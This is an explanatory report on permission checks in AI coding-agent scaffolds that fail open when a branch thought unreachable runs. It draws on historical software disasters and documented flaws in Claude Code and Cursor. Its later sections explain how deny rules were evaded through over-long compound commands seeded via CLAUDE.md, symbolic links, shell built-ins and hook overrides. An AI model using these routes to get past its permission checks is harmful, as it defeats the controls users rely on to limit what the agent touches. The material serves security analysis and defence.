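# Guard conditions in AI agent code that are wrongly believed unreachable

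## What a guard condition is and what "unreachable" means

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a web client, in a loop. The model only produces text, so an ordinary program called the scaffold, or harness, handles the tool calls. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, then searches the reply for tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command or function with particular arguments. It runs each call or declines to, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

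The agent touches files and networks only through the scaffold, so the scaffold is the natural place for protections. These are implemented as branches in code. A guard condition is the test that decides whether a branch runs. In "if the path is on the list, refuse", the guard condition is "the path is on the list". A dangerous branch is one that skips or weakens a protection. Programmers usually have a reason for writing one, such as speed, an awkward error case, or an old configuration, and they sometimes leave it in place because they believe its guard condition can never be true.

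### Permission rules and the sandbox

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule makes the program stop and ask the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. The program, not the model, enforces these rules, so instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program permits.

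Deny rules for shell commands match the text of the command, and differently written commands can often start the same program. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". For restrictions that must hold however the command is written, the company points users to the sandbox, an isolated environment where the operating system limits the code's access to files and the network.

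"Ask" differs from the other two because it postpones the decision, so the result depends on who is there to answer. When Claude Code is about to read a file from a network location, it normally prompts the user. In dontAsk mode it refuses the read instead, and in bypassPermissions mode it goes ahead without prompting. Anthropic tells users to choose bypassPermissions only inside containers or virtual machines where the agent can do no damage. "Ask" is also the fallback when the program can't analyze a command. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts for any command it cannot fully parse and for every command longer than 10,000 characters. This is sensible when a person is at the keyboard, but otherwise the outcome depends on a setting that somebody chose elsewhere.

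### A function that stops checking at 100 paths

The following scaffold code is invented, and short enough to keep in mind.

```
function check(call, deny_list):
    paths = file_paths_in(call)
    if length(paths) > 100:          // guard condition
        return "ask"                 // dangerous branch: no comparison
    for each path in paths:
        if path matches deny_list:
            return "deny"
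    return "allow"
```

function decide(call, deny_list, unattended):
    answer = check(call, deny_list)
    if answer == "ask" and unattended:
        return "allow"
    return answer
```

The first function compares the file paths in a tool call with the deny list, but if there are more than 100 paths, it skips the comparison, perhaps because it was slow, and returns "ask". The second function handles unattended runs, where nobody can answer a prompt, and treats "ask" as "allow". In an unattended run, a call that names 101 paths is therefore allowed even if every path is on the deny list. If someone objects, the author replies that nobody sends more than 100 paths.

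Each function is defensible alone. Whoever wrote `check` could assume that a person would look at the long list. Whoever wrote `decide` could assume that "ask" meant a borderline call, never an unexamined one. A system fails open if it permits an action when a check cannot be completed, and fails closed if it refuses. Together these two functions fail open, though no single line in either makes this obvious.

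### Reachability

To judge the author's reply one needs a definition. Let I be the input domain, the set of all inputs the program may receive. Let E be the environment assumptions, the statements about users, files, network and configuration that the author takes for granted. A branch b is reachable if some input in I, in some environment that satisfies E, makes execution enter b:

> reachable(b) ⟺ ∃ i ∈ I, ∃ e satisfying E : the run of the program on i in e enters b

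b is unreachable if the run never enters it for any input in I and any environment that satisfies E. Reachability therefore depends on the program and also on I and E, which the code usually does not specify. Two engineers can read the same function correctly and still disagree about whether a branch is reachable because they have different inputs or machines in mind.

In the running example, the answer is different for each choice of I and E. The worrying outcome is an "allow" for a call whose paths were never compared with the deny list.

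| Inputs permitted (I) | Environment assumed (E) | Can an unchecked "allow" occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists that people type by hand, 20 paths at most | Attended or unattended | No |
| Lists of any length | A person answers every prompt | No: the dangerous branch runs, but a person decides |
| Lists of any length | Some runs are unattended | Yes |
| Lists of at most 50 paths, because the tool's format has a cap | Some runs are unattended | No, until someone raises the cap |

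"Nobody sends 100 paths" belongs to the first row because it describes how people have behaved so far. In an agent, the model writes the path lists. A model could put several hundred files into one call simply because its task is to rename a function throughout a large project. It could also do so because of something it read in a file or on a web page. Unless other code enforces a limit, the right choice of I is every list that the model can emit and the tool's format accepts.

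I and E make the last row easy to miss. The branch there really is unreachable until a later change to another file makes it reachable, while `check` stays unchanged. In general, a larger I or a weaker E can make an unreachable branch reachable, but never the reverse. A claim of unreachability can therefore go out of date without anyone editing the code it describes. Some definitions allow for this. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software*, a topic in its software engineering handbook, counts any logic branch that cannot run "under current configuration" as dead or dormant. *Dead Code Elimination*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, likewise notes that code may be unreachable only under certain run-time conditions.

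With agents, I and E also overlap. An agent's input is a sequence of tool calls, and an early call may write a settings file that a later check reads. An author who includes "the settings are as I left them" in E is then assuming something the agent can change.

A single concrete pair of permitted input and environment that drives execution into a branch, called a witness, proves the branch reachable. Proving a branch unreachable requires covering every permitted pair, which even a million runs may not do. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step of the program keeps true. Here, the invariant "the list never holds more than 50 paths" would prove the branch unreachable, since it contradicts the guard condition. An analysis is sound if it never calls a branch unreachable when the branch is reachable under the stated assumptions. No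 method can decide reachability for every program, so a sound tool must sometimes leave the question undecided.

### Dead, deactivated and defensive code

Programmers tend to call any branch they do not expect to run "dead code". The aviation industry has had to be more precise, because its regulators want a reason for every piece of software on an aircraft. Keaton (2010), in *Proposed revision of XYQ*, a draft entry for an international guide to programming-language vulnerabilities, quotes the definitions from DO-178B, the industry's standard for airborne software until DO-178C replaced it in 2011. Dead code cannot run in an operational configuration of the target computer and does not trace back to any requirement. Deactivated code is included by design, and either is not intended to run, as with the unused part of an older component, or runs only in certain configurations, such as when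 a hardware pin has a particular setting.

DO-178C tightened this vocabulary. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide to the changes, *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), attributes dead code to design errors and classes it as a type of extraneous code, which is any code that does not trace to a requirement. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), developers should remove extraneous code whether or not it can run. They may keep it in the source only if they show that it is absent from the executable and that procedures keep it out of future releases.

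For scaffolds, the more useful change in DO-178C concerns deactivated code. According to the FAA, some developers working under DO-178B had worried only about the switch that keeps such code off. DO-178C makes clear that the development of the deactivated code must also comply with the standard. By the same rule, a cap of 50 paths in the running example would not excuse developers from checking what the branch behind it does if it runs. That branch skips the deny list, which would be hard to justify.

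Defensive code is written for errors that should not happen. Keaton includes checks for conditions that are "apparently impossible for a given system", for example because a library routine has already tested for them. A defensive branch has to do something safe when such a condition occurs. The 100-path branch drops the protection, so it is not defensive code, although whoever wrote it may well think of it as a defensive way to handle an absurd input.

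A defensive branch can look dead even though it can run, as a C coding rule from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University shows. In *MSC07-C. Detect and remove dead code*, SEI defines dead code as code that is never executed, treats it as a likely sign of a logic error, and asks programmers to find out why it never runs before they resolve it. The rule makes an exception for "seemingly dead code" that makes software resilient. SEI's example is a function that takes a Color, a type with the named values Red, Green and Blue, and has a case for each name plus a default case. The default looks dead because the other cases cover all three names, but in C a variable of this type can also hold other integers. When SEI's sample program converts the number 123 to a Color, the default case runs. A second exception lets programmers temporarily remove code they may need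 later. SEI has since deprecated and merged MSC07-C, but both exceptions survive in the related rule MSC12-C, which adds a third for unused functions in exported libraries and for code that one build leaves out but another platform might include.

Even SEI's examples of truly dead code differ in how much they assume. In one, a branch runs only if a pointer is set, but the only path that sets the pointer returns from the function before reaching the branch, whatever the input or machine settings. In another, a loop visits the characters of a string up to a previously measured length, and a branch inside the loop runs only at the terminating zero, which lies one place past the last character visited. That branch is dead only if nothing shortens the string between the measurement and the test, a small environment assumption that the code does not state.

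The much later final draft of the international guide for which Keaton drafted the entry, by the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024), explicitly extends the entry to code "believed to be dead, but which is inadvertently executed". This can happen through name resolution. Some languages let several functions share a name and have the compiler pick the best match for each call, so the compiler may pick a function that the developer thought nobody used. ISO/IEC also caution that a condition that always gives the same value may indicate an earlier bug, or merely tests that cover too few paths through the code. The second explanation could apply even when an engineer has seen the guard `length(paths) > 100` evaluate to false ten thousand times.

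### The weakness classes

MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to security flaws. Four of its classes relate to guard conditions.

- MITRE's *CWE-561*, Dead Code, is for products that contain code which can never run.
- MITRE's *CWE-570*, Expression is Always False, is for a test that no input can satisfy.
- MITRE's *Reachable Assertion*, CWE-617, is for a statement of the form "this must be true here" that an attacker can make fail, so that the program exits or does something worse than necessary.
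- MITRE's *CWE-636*, Not Failing Securely, is for a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than it could have chosen.

None of the four exactly describes the mistake in the running example. CWE-636 covers what the branch does once it runs. MITRE illustrates it with a network switch, a device that sends each message only to the port that needs it. When the switch's address table overflows, the switch may start broadcasting traffic to every port, where an eavesdropper can pick it up. This is very close to the 100-path function, because the designer has to decide what happens when the table is full, and the chosen behavior keeps traffic moving but gives up the protection. An attacker can also fill the table on purpose with forged addresses, so the switch isn't safe just because overflows are rare in ordinary use.

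CWE-617 (Reachable Assertion) is the closest match to what the programmer believes in these cases, since people write assertions that they believe cannot fail. A failed assertion usually does less harm, because it stops the program without granting anything.

In the CWE-561 entry in version 5.0 of its catalogue, from October 2026, MITRE notes that people use "dead code" in several senses and says it plans to work on the ambiguity. MITRE adds that attackers can sometimes run dead code by first exploiting another flaw, such as a memory error that lets them redirect execution. Calling code "dead" in the strict sense therefore still relies on an assumption in E that the program's memory is intact.

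### Two opposite errors

A programmer may think a dangerous branch is unreachable when it can in fact run, as in the 100-path function. The opposite mistake is to think a protective check is reachable when it never runs.

Apple's "goto fail" bug of 2014 is the standard example of the reverse error, in which code that seems reachable never runs. When a device opens an encrypted connection, it has to check a signature to confirm that it is connected to the right server. SEI explains that Apple's code for this had a stray second `goto fail` on line 631 of `sslKeyExchange.c`. The instruction jumps to the end of the function. Its indentation made it look like part of the `if` statement above it, but it belonged to no condition and so ran every time. The call that would have verified the signature came after the jump, which made it dead code. MITRE describes the bug as a chain in which misplaced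 control flow led to dead code, then to a missing certificate check and a wrong status code, and finally to a connection open to man-in-the-middle attacks. It suggests that the misleading indentation may also have made the flaw harder for human auditors to see.

A protective check can also disappear less visibly, during compilation. ISO/IEC warn that a compiler may remove defensive code meant to catch hardware errors because its analysis treats that code as unreachable. Reviewers still see the check in the source, but the program users run doesn't contain it.

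The two errors have to be found in different ways. A dead-code tool has a fair chance of catching a case like "goto fail", where the verification call really is unreachable, and so does a plain test that submits a bad signature and checks that it is refused. Neither method helps much with the 100-path function. A dead-code tool has nothing to report because the dangerous branch is reachable. A test that submits one forbidden path and checks for "deny" will pass because the deny-list comparison works on every call of ordinary size. Exposing the fault requires a test with the unattended setting on and a list longer than the author thought anyone would send.

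## Earlier software failures in branches thought impossible

The 100-path function is invented, but real programs have failed in much the same way, sometimes with serious consequences. Four of these failures are documented in unusual detail. In each, people had ruled out a condition, usually on reasonable grounds that later stopped holding. An old program reused on a new rocket encountered speeds its designers had not planned for. A counter in a medical machine overflowed. A stockbroker's retired code started running again, and a file at an internet company grew past a limit that had seemed generous.

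### Reuse in a new setting

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from Kourou on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to the conversion of a single number.

The number was horizontal bias, a variable in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and movement. It rose with horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, and any larger value caused an error. The engineers had examined every operation that might raise an error and found seven variables at risk. To keep the computer's workload under 80%, they protected only four of them. They reasoned that the other three, including horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

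The conclusion was correct for Ariane 4, the rocket that already flew with this software, because its path during the first 40 seconds of flight keeps horizontal bias below the limit. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against any trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. In the terms used earlier, E contained the assumption "the rocket flies like an Ariane 4". Reviewers had little chance of noticing it because the source code did not include a reason for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the volume of documentation hid the decision from outsiders.

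The calculation that failed was meant to align the unit before launch, and its results were useless after lift-off. On earlier Arianes, it kept running into the flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but the engineers kept the feature so that the rocket would share software with its predecessor.

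The overflow occurred in a useless calculation, but the unit's response to it made it fatal. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any software error, because the designers had random hardware faults in mind and expected a backup to take over. The backup ran the same program on the same flight, and it had failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds before the active unit did. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position, and the rocket turned until aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

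According to Lions, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight code and in the documents that justify it, and give those documents as much attention as the code. It also recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, so that this branch would not run in flight.

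### Arithmetic limits

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Nobody officially investigated the accidents (Leveson, *Medical Devices*). The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), draws instead on lawsuits, letters and government files.

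The last accident happened in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. The machine had a turntable that moved different equipment into the path of the beam. One position held only a mirror and a lamp, which showed the operator where the beam would fall on the patient. The beam was never supposed to come on in that position, so the software checked the position of the equipment before treatment. A variable named Class3 determined whether this check took place. A value other than zero meant "check", and zero meant that the settings were already consistent. While the operator prepared the machine, a routine ran again and again, and on each pass it added one to Class3. In simplified form:

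```
Class3 = Class3 + 1          // one byte: after 255 comes 0
if Class3 != 0:              // guard condition
    check_position()
// if Class3 is 0, no check takes place
```

The program only ever added to Class3, but one byte can hold only the values 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass Class3 returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The routine could run several hundred times during a single set-up, so this happened regularly. It did harm only if the operator pressed the "set" button at that exact moment, as happened in Yakima. The patient there should have received 86 rads in total and may have received between 8,000 and 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April from complications of the overdose. AECL repaired the code by giving Class3 a fixed nonzero value on every pass instead of adding to it.

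Leveson and Turner document a broad belief that the machine could not overdose a patient, but they don't report anyone arguing specifically that Class3 could not return to zero. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justification. When the Yakima hospital reported an earlier injury, AECL replied in February 1986 with what Leveson and Turner describe as two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the injury down to "cause unknown". The following month a patient in Tyler, Texas, received a fatal overdose, and an AECL engineer reportedly told the hospital there that an overdose was impossible. A second Tyler patient died after an overdose in April.

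The Tyler accidents came from a different bug, in the code for editing a prescription. A physicist in Chicago found the same bug in an older machine, the Therac-20, where it blew fuses whenever a new class of students arrived and typed in unusual ways. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that kept the beam off. AECL had relied on software for much of this protection in the Therac-25, so the same bug was lethal there. After the second Yakima accident, the company announced a hardware interlock for the turntable and a circuit to stop the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level, neither of which depends on the software being free of bugs.

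### Revived code

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

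Knight's order router filled each customer order, known as the "parent" order, by sending one or more smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's features, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. The code ran only if an order carried a certain flag, and no order was supposed to carry that flag after the feature was retired. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the code would no longer stop when the parent order was complete, but this did no harm while nobody ran it.

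In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The programmers reused Power Peg's old flag to turn on the new feature, and intended to delete Power Peg in the same release. The plan was safe as long as the release reached all eight servers. A technician missed one, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. When the market opened, orders with the flag reached that server and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares.

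From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Then, during the incident, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This rollback, normally a cautious step, put Power Peg back into service on those servers while flagged orders were still coming in, and the losses grew.

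Knight seems to have relied on the flag as its only protection. The FAA criticized some aviation developers for treating deactivated code the same way. The SEC found that Knight had taken no measures against "inadvertent activation", and that a written rule requiring it to retest Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing stop. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

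### Growth past a limit

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, and it scores each request for signs that a bot sent it. The scoring model reads a list of input traits, called features, from a file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes. To save time, the software reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit looked safe.

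On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of some tables they could already access indirectly. The query that built the feature file listed the columns of a table, which it identified by name but not by database. After the change, the query also returned the columns of the underlying copies. Cloudflare (2025) writes that this more than doubled the number of rows. The number of features must have more than tripled, because it rose from about 60 to over 200.

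The code detected that the limit had been exceeded and returned an error. The calling code then used `unwrap`, a Rust function that extracts an operation's result if it succeeded and crashes the running thread if it did not. Programmers often use it when they are confident that the operation cannot fail. Visitors to many sites saw error pages from about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an older file, and all systems were working normally at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

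The same file caused a quieter failure for customers still on an older version of the software. Their traffic kept flowing, but every request received a bot score of zero. This error happened to favor blocking, so any customer who had told Cloudflare to block bots would have turned away real people. For anyone designing a guard for an agent, this second failure is arguably the worse one, because the software produced an answer without having examined anything, just as the 100-path function does.

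Cloudflare's planned repairs included checking the configuration files that its own systems generate as strictly as files from users. The company had in effect defined I too narrowly by assuming that internal files would look like the previous ones. It also planned to add more global "kill switches" for turning features off in an emergency. On 5 December 2025 a kill switch set off a second outage, which according to Cloudflare (2025) affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had used the switch to skip a type of rule they had never used it on before. Code that ran later relied on data that the skipped rule would have created, and crashed. Cloudflare notes that the error had gone undetected for many years.

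Any of the four kinds of failure could affect the 100-path function.

| How the belief fails | Earlier case | A version in the 100-path function |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse in a new setting | Ariane 5 | A team moves the scaffold from a desktop editor, where a person answers prompts, to a server that runs overnight |
| Arithmetic limit | Therac-25 | The program keeps the number of paths in one byte, so a list of 256 counts as empty and the loop compares nothing |
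| Revived code | Knight Capital | A new release reuses an old "unattended" setting for something else, and `decide` still reads it in the old sense |
| Growth past a limit | Cloudflare | The project grows until an ordinary renaming task touches 101 files |

In the arithmetic case, the fault is present from the start, because the branch is unreachable only for the numbers the programmer had in mind. The failures in the other three rows require a later change, so a reviewer who approved the code when it was new could have been right.

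### Errors that developers did not expect to see

Famous disasters give little idea of how common this is in ordinary software. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data, about 40 from each system. It classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

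In 44 of these 48 cases (92%), the software detected and explicitly signaled a non-fatal error, but the code meant to handle it did so incorrectly. Mishandled errors played a part in only 25% of the less serious failures.

Yuan and colleagues attribute 35% of the catastrophic failures to trivial mistakes in error handlers, the code that runs when an error occurs. In 25% of the failures, the handler ignored the error or only logged it. In 8%, it shut down the whole system in response to an overly broad class of errors, and in 2% it still contained a programmer's note such as "TODO". One handler with such a note brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, finding the mistake required some knowledge of the system, but any test that ran every line of the handler would have exposed it. A further 34% involved complex bugs, where developers had not foreseen a particular situation.

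In all but one of the cases, the developers had anticipated that an operation could fail and had written a check for the error. They had put much less work into handling the error once it was detected. Yuan and colleagues think one reason is that developers may believe an error will never occur or will occur only very rarely.

In the database HBase, one error handler was empty except for the comment "Will never happen". The code created a time range from a timestamp to the same timestamp plus one, and the error could occur only if the end of the range came before the start. This happens when the timestamp is the largest number the variable can hold, because adding one makes it wrap around to a negative number. The Therac-25 counter also wrapped around, though its range was far smaller. Ignoring the error could have led to data loss, and the developers later added proper handling.

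Yuan and colleagues recommend handling errors defensively even when the developer thinks they are impossible, since the developer may be wrong and later changes to the code may make them possible. They also built a checker, Aspirator, that searches Java programs for the three kinds of trivial mistake. It found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and raised 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of these findings to the developers, who had confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17 by the time of publication. Developers already ran established bug-finding tools on most of the systems, and some also practiced fault injection, which means causing errors on purpose to see how a program responds. If the developers of the four Java systems in the original sample had used Aspirator and fixed what it found, they could have prevented a third of those systems' catastrophic failures.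 Yuan and colleagues also ran Aspirator on its own code and found five empty handlers.

The 92% figure comes from only 48 failures, 21 of them in HBase, and all five systems belong to one branch of computing. Yuan and colleagues also cite a much lower figure from an earlier study of IBM's MVS operating system, where faulty error recovery caused 36% of high-impact failures and 21% of all failures between 1986 and 1989. In both studies, bad error handling was more common among the serious failures than among the rest.

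The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 suggests that newer programming languages have not removed the problem. Java requires programmers to write a handler for many kinds of error, but some leave it empty. Rust requires them to acknowledge that an operation may fail, but a call to `unwrap` meets that requirement. In both languages, programmers can assume that an operation won't fail without giving the compiler any evidence. Ariane 5 is similar, since its software correctly detected the overflow but then shut down a healthy unit. The Therac-25 counter and Power Peg cases differ because no error was raised at the decisive point, so better error handling there would not have helped.

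### Impossible branches that stayed impossible

All of this evidence comes from programs that failed. When a programmer correctly judges a branch impossible, there is no outage to investigate, so nobody counts the case. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias, since their sample leaves out the many errors that programs caught and handled correctly.

Ariane is a small example of the bias. The engineers left three variables unprotected, and Lions reports an overflow in only one of them, horizontal bias. Even for that variable, their reasoning had held on every Ariane 4 flight with the same type of unit. Had Ariane 5 never flown, the decision to leave the variables unprotected would probably be forgotten or seen as a sensible way to save computer time.

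Aspirator's results come closer to a proper rate, because they include the handlers in which it found nothing wrong. It analyzed 36,745 handlers and found bugs in about one in 300. But this is the rate of visibly bad handlers, and it doesn't measure how often programmers are wrong about what is impossible. Aspirator misses handlers that look reasonable but do the wrong thing, and it may flag an empty handler even if the error can never occur.

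Published failures can't show how likely a particular claim of "this never happens" is to be false. Even a known low probability would not settle whether to leave a dangerous branch in place, because the harm depends heavily on what other safeguards exist. The editing bug that killed two patients on the Therac-25 in Tyler only blew fuses on the Therac-20 in Chicago, because the Therac-20 had hardware interlocks.

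## Permission checks in coding agents that stopped applying

Coding agents also have layered protections, and the first layer for shell commands is usually a permission check. This check is harder to write than you might expect from the 100-path function, because a single shell line can start several programs, pass the output of one to the next, set variables and overwrite files. The scaffold has to work out what the line will do before any of it runs, which isn't always possible.

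### How a coding agent judges a command

Claude Code makes a convenient example because Anthropic documents its procedure closely. In outline, the program takes five steps.

1. It splits the command into parts. Shells have symbols that mean "then", "if that worked" or "send the output to", and Claude Code cuts the line at each of them. For deny and ask rules, it also looks at commands nested inside other commands, for example in the body of a loop.
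2. It strips wrappers. Some programs do nothing except run another program, say with a time limit. Claude Code removes a fixed list of these so that a rule about the inner program still matches.
3. It compares each part with the deny, ask and allow rules, and with a built-in list of read-only commands that need no approval. If a part writes its output to a file, the program checks that file against the file rules as well.
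4. It combines the verdicts. One denied part is enough to refuse the whole command, whereas every part must pass before the command can run without a prompt.
5. It runs the command, refuses it or asks.

Each step can run into a case it can't settle, so each needs a fallback.

| Where the procedure gets stuck | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| It can't parse the command, or the command is too long to analyze | Asks, in Manual mode |
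| A wrapper is not on the list | Treats the wrapper as the program, so rules about the inner program may not match |
| No rule covers a part, and it isn't read-only | Asks, in Manual mode |
| A file tool can't determine where a path leads | Refuses |
| The verdict is "ask" and nobody is there | Depends on the permission mode |

In the last row, something has to replace the person's answer. The dontAsk and bypassPermissions modes described earlier do this, as does auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the action. A company that builds Claude Code into its own product can also supply a function that answers permission requests.

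The fourth step has a simple mathematical form. Rank the verdicts by strictness, with allow < ask < deny. For a command with parts p₁ to pₙ, the right verdict is the strictest one that any part receives:

> verdict(command) = max( v(p₁), v(p₂), …, v(pₙ) )

If the program skips a part, that part's verdict is unknown, and the strictest verdict overall could be "deny". Substituting "ask" is safe for a user who has no deny rules, because no part could have received anything stricter, but it may be too lenient for a user who has one.

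### The limit of 50 parts

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, and within days the security company Adversa AI found a dangerous branch in it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) explains that complicated commands had been freezing the user interface, so Anthropic's engineers capped the analysis at 50 parts. If a command had more than 50, the program analyzed none of them and returned "ask". The `check` function at the start of this report has the same logic, but it counts paths instead of parts and its limit is 100 instead of 50.

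A comment in the code gave the reason for the choice: "Fifty is generous: legitimate user commands don't split that wide." According to the same comment, "ask" was a safe default because the program could not prove that a command that split that wide was safe.

The comment was probably right about people typing commands by hand. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) acknowledges that developers rarely chain 50 commands that way. But in Claude Code the model writes the commands, partly based on files it has read. One of these is CLAUDE.md, where a project's authors leave instructions for the agent. If that file lists several dozen build steps, the model may join them into one command, in which case whoever wrote the file has chosen how many parts the command has.

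Adversa AI adds that builds with more than 50 steps are routine in large projects. It gives no count, and the steps need not all be in one command, so it is hard to say how often an innocent project crossed the limit. That frequency matters less for a deny rule, because people write deny rules to stop commands that should not run. The comment covered only legitimate commands, so it left out of I, the set of permitted inputs, the commands that the rule was meant to catch.

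Adversa AI tried a forbidden program both alone and inside a command with more parts than the limit allowed. Claude Code refused to run the program alone. For the longer command, it displayed a prompt that described the parts as "too many to safety-check individually" and asked whether to proceed. SecurityWeek reports that users got no indication that Claude Code had ignored their deny rules. The prompt did indicate that the check was incomplete, but users could not tell from it that one of their own rules would have blocked the command. The model itself provided some protection by recognizing and refusing some of the obviously malicious commands in Adversa AI's tests.

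The larger worry was about unattended runs. Salmon (2026) reports in *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* that many production environments already rely on automatic approval. Most of the people Salmon quotes about the danger run or work for security companies, several of which sell controls for AI agents, so they have an interest in raising alarm. Adversa AI also writes that the fallback is approved automatically in automated pipelines, but in the over-limit test it describes, someone still had to accept a prompt. An unattended run could have ended in approval or refusal, depending on which of Anthropic's permission modes was set.

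Adversa AI also argues that the cap shows security checks competing with users' work for tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. This doesn't fit the case well, because the recorded complaint was a frozen interface and comparing a rule with a piece of text needs no language model. Adversa AI itself calls deny-rule checks "cheap string matching" when it proposes a repair.

### What version 2.1.90 repaired

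The leaked code contained a newer parser without this fault, which checked complex commands against the deny rules before falling back to "ask". According to SC Media's *claude code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*, this parser was not yet in public builds. Anthropic's customers were therefore still running the faulty version.

Accounts of the case often name version 2.1.90 as the fix, but the evidence is thin. On 4 April, Adversa AI added a note to its report that this version had "seemingly" fixed the problem. The note rests on one phrase in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), where the entry for 2.1.90, dated 1 April, includes a fix for "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation". The phrase fits the fault fairly well, since the program fails to parse a command, falls back, and weakens a denial into something else. However, the entry concerns the tool for PowerShell,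 the Windows command language, and does not mention a limit on parts. The 50-part limit was in the code for Bash, a shell common on Linux and macOS. Anthropic may have fixed both tools and described only one, or fixed Bash in a different release.

Anthropic now states that a deny rule applies when any part of a compound command matches it, and gives no maximum number of parts.

Other releases that April fixed more cases in which a denial had become a prompt. Version 2.1.98 fixed deny rules that became prompts when a command changed directory and ran a chain of other programs. Version 2.1.101 fixed a problem with hooks, which are scripts that users install to check tool calls. A hook's "ask" could override a "deny" from the rules. The program had both results and used the milder one, although the formula above requires the stricter, so the failure did not come from anything being too long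 or complex to check.

In a related timing fault in version 2.1.110, one kind of hook could change a tool call's arguments, and the program did not check the changed arguments against the deny rules. The check in effect relied on the arguments staying the same until the call ran.

Anthropic's list also includes a bug that required neither an attacker nor a long command. If the name in a permission rule matched a built-in JavaScript property name, such as `toString`, Claude Code silently ignored the whole settings file, so the user would have lost every deny rule in it. Presumably nobody had considered that a rule might have such a name.

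### Names that stand for something else

Permission rules usually refer to files and programs by name, and several flaws came from assuming that a name settles what will happen.

A symbolic link is a file that points to another file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes how Claude Code compared deny rules only with the path the agent requested. If a user had denied access to a file, the agent could still read it by requesting a link to it, because the deny rule did not apply. The advisory rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.7. Claude Code now checks both the requested path and the file it leads to, and applies a deny rule if either matches but an allow rule only if both do.

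The same assumption remained elsewhere in the program. Until Anthropic changed it in version 2.1.89, the program checked some allow rules for absolute paths against only the requested path, even if that path contained a link. The reverse flaw, fixed in version 2.1.268, involved links in the user's own rule rather than in the agent's request. When a user wrote a deny rule using a linked directory, the rule did not cover the same files under their real location.

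Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mistakenly trusted some shell built-ins, which are commands that the shell carries out itself without starting a separate program (CVE-2026-22708). Cursor's agent could run without prompts if it kept to a list of approved commands, but some built-ins ran even though they were not on the list. Built-ins look harmless because many of them only change the shell's own settings, but programs that run later read those settings, so a built-in could change what an approved command did. This is another case of the overlap between I and E, since one tool call alters the environment in which the scaffold checks the next. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3.

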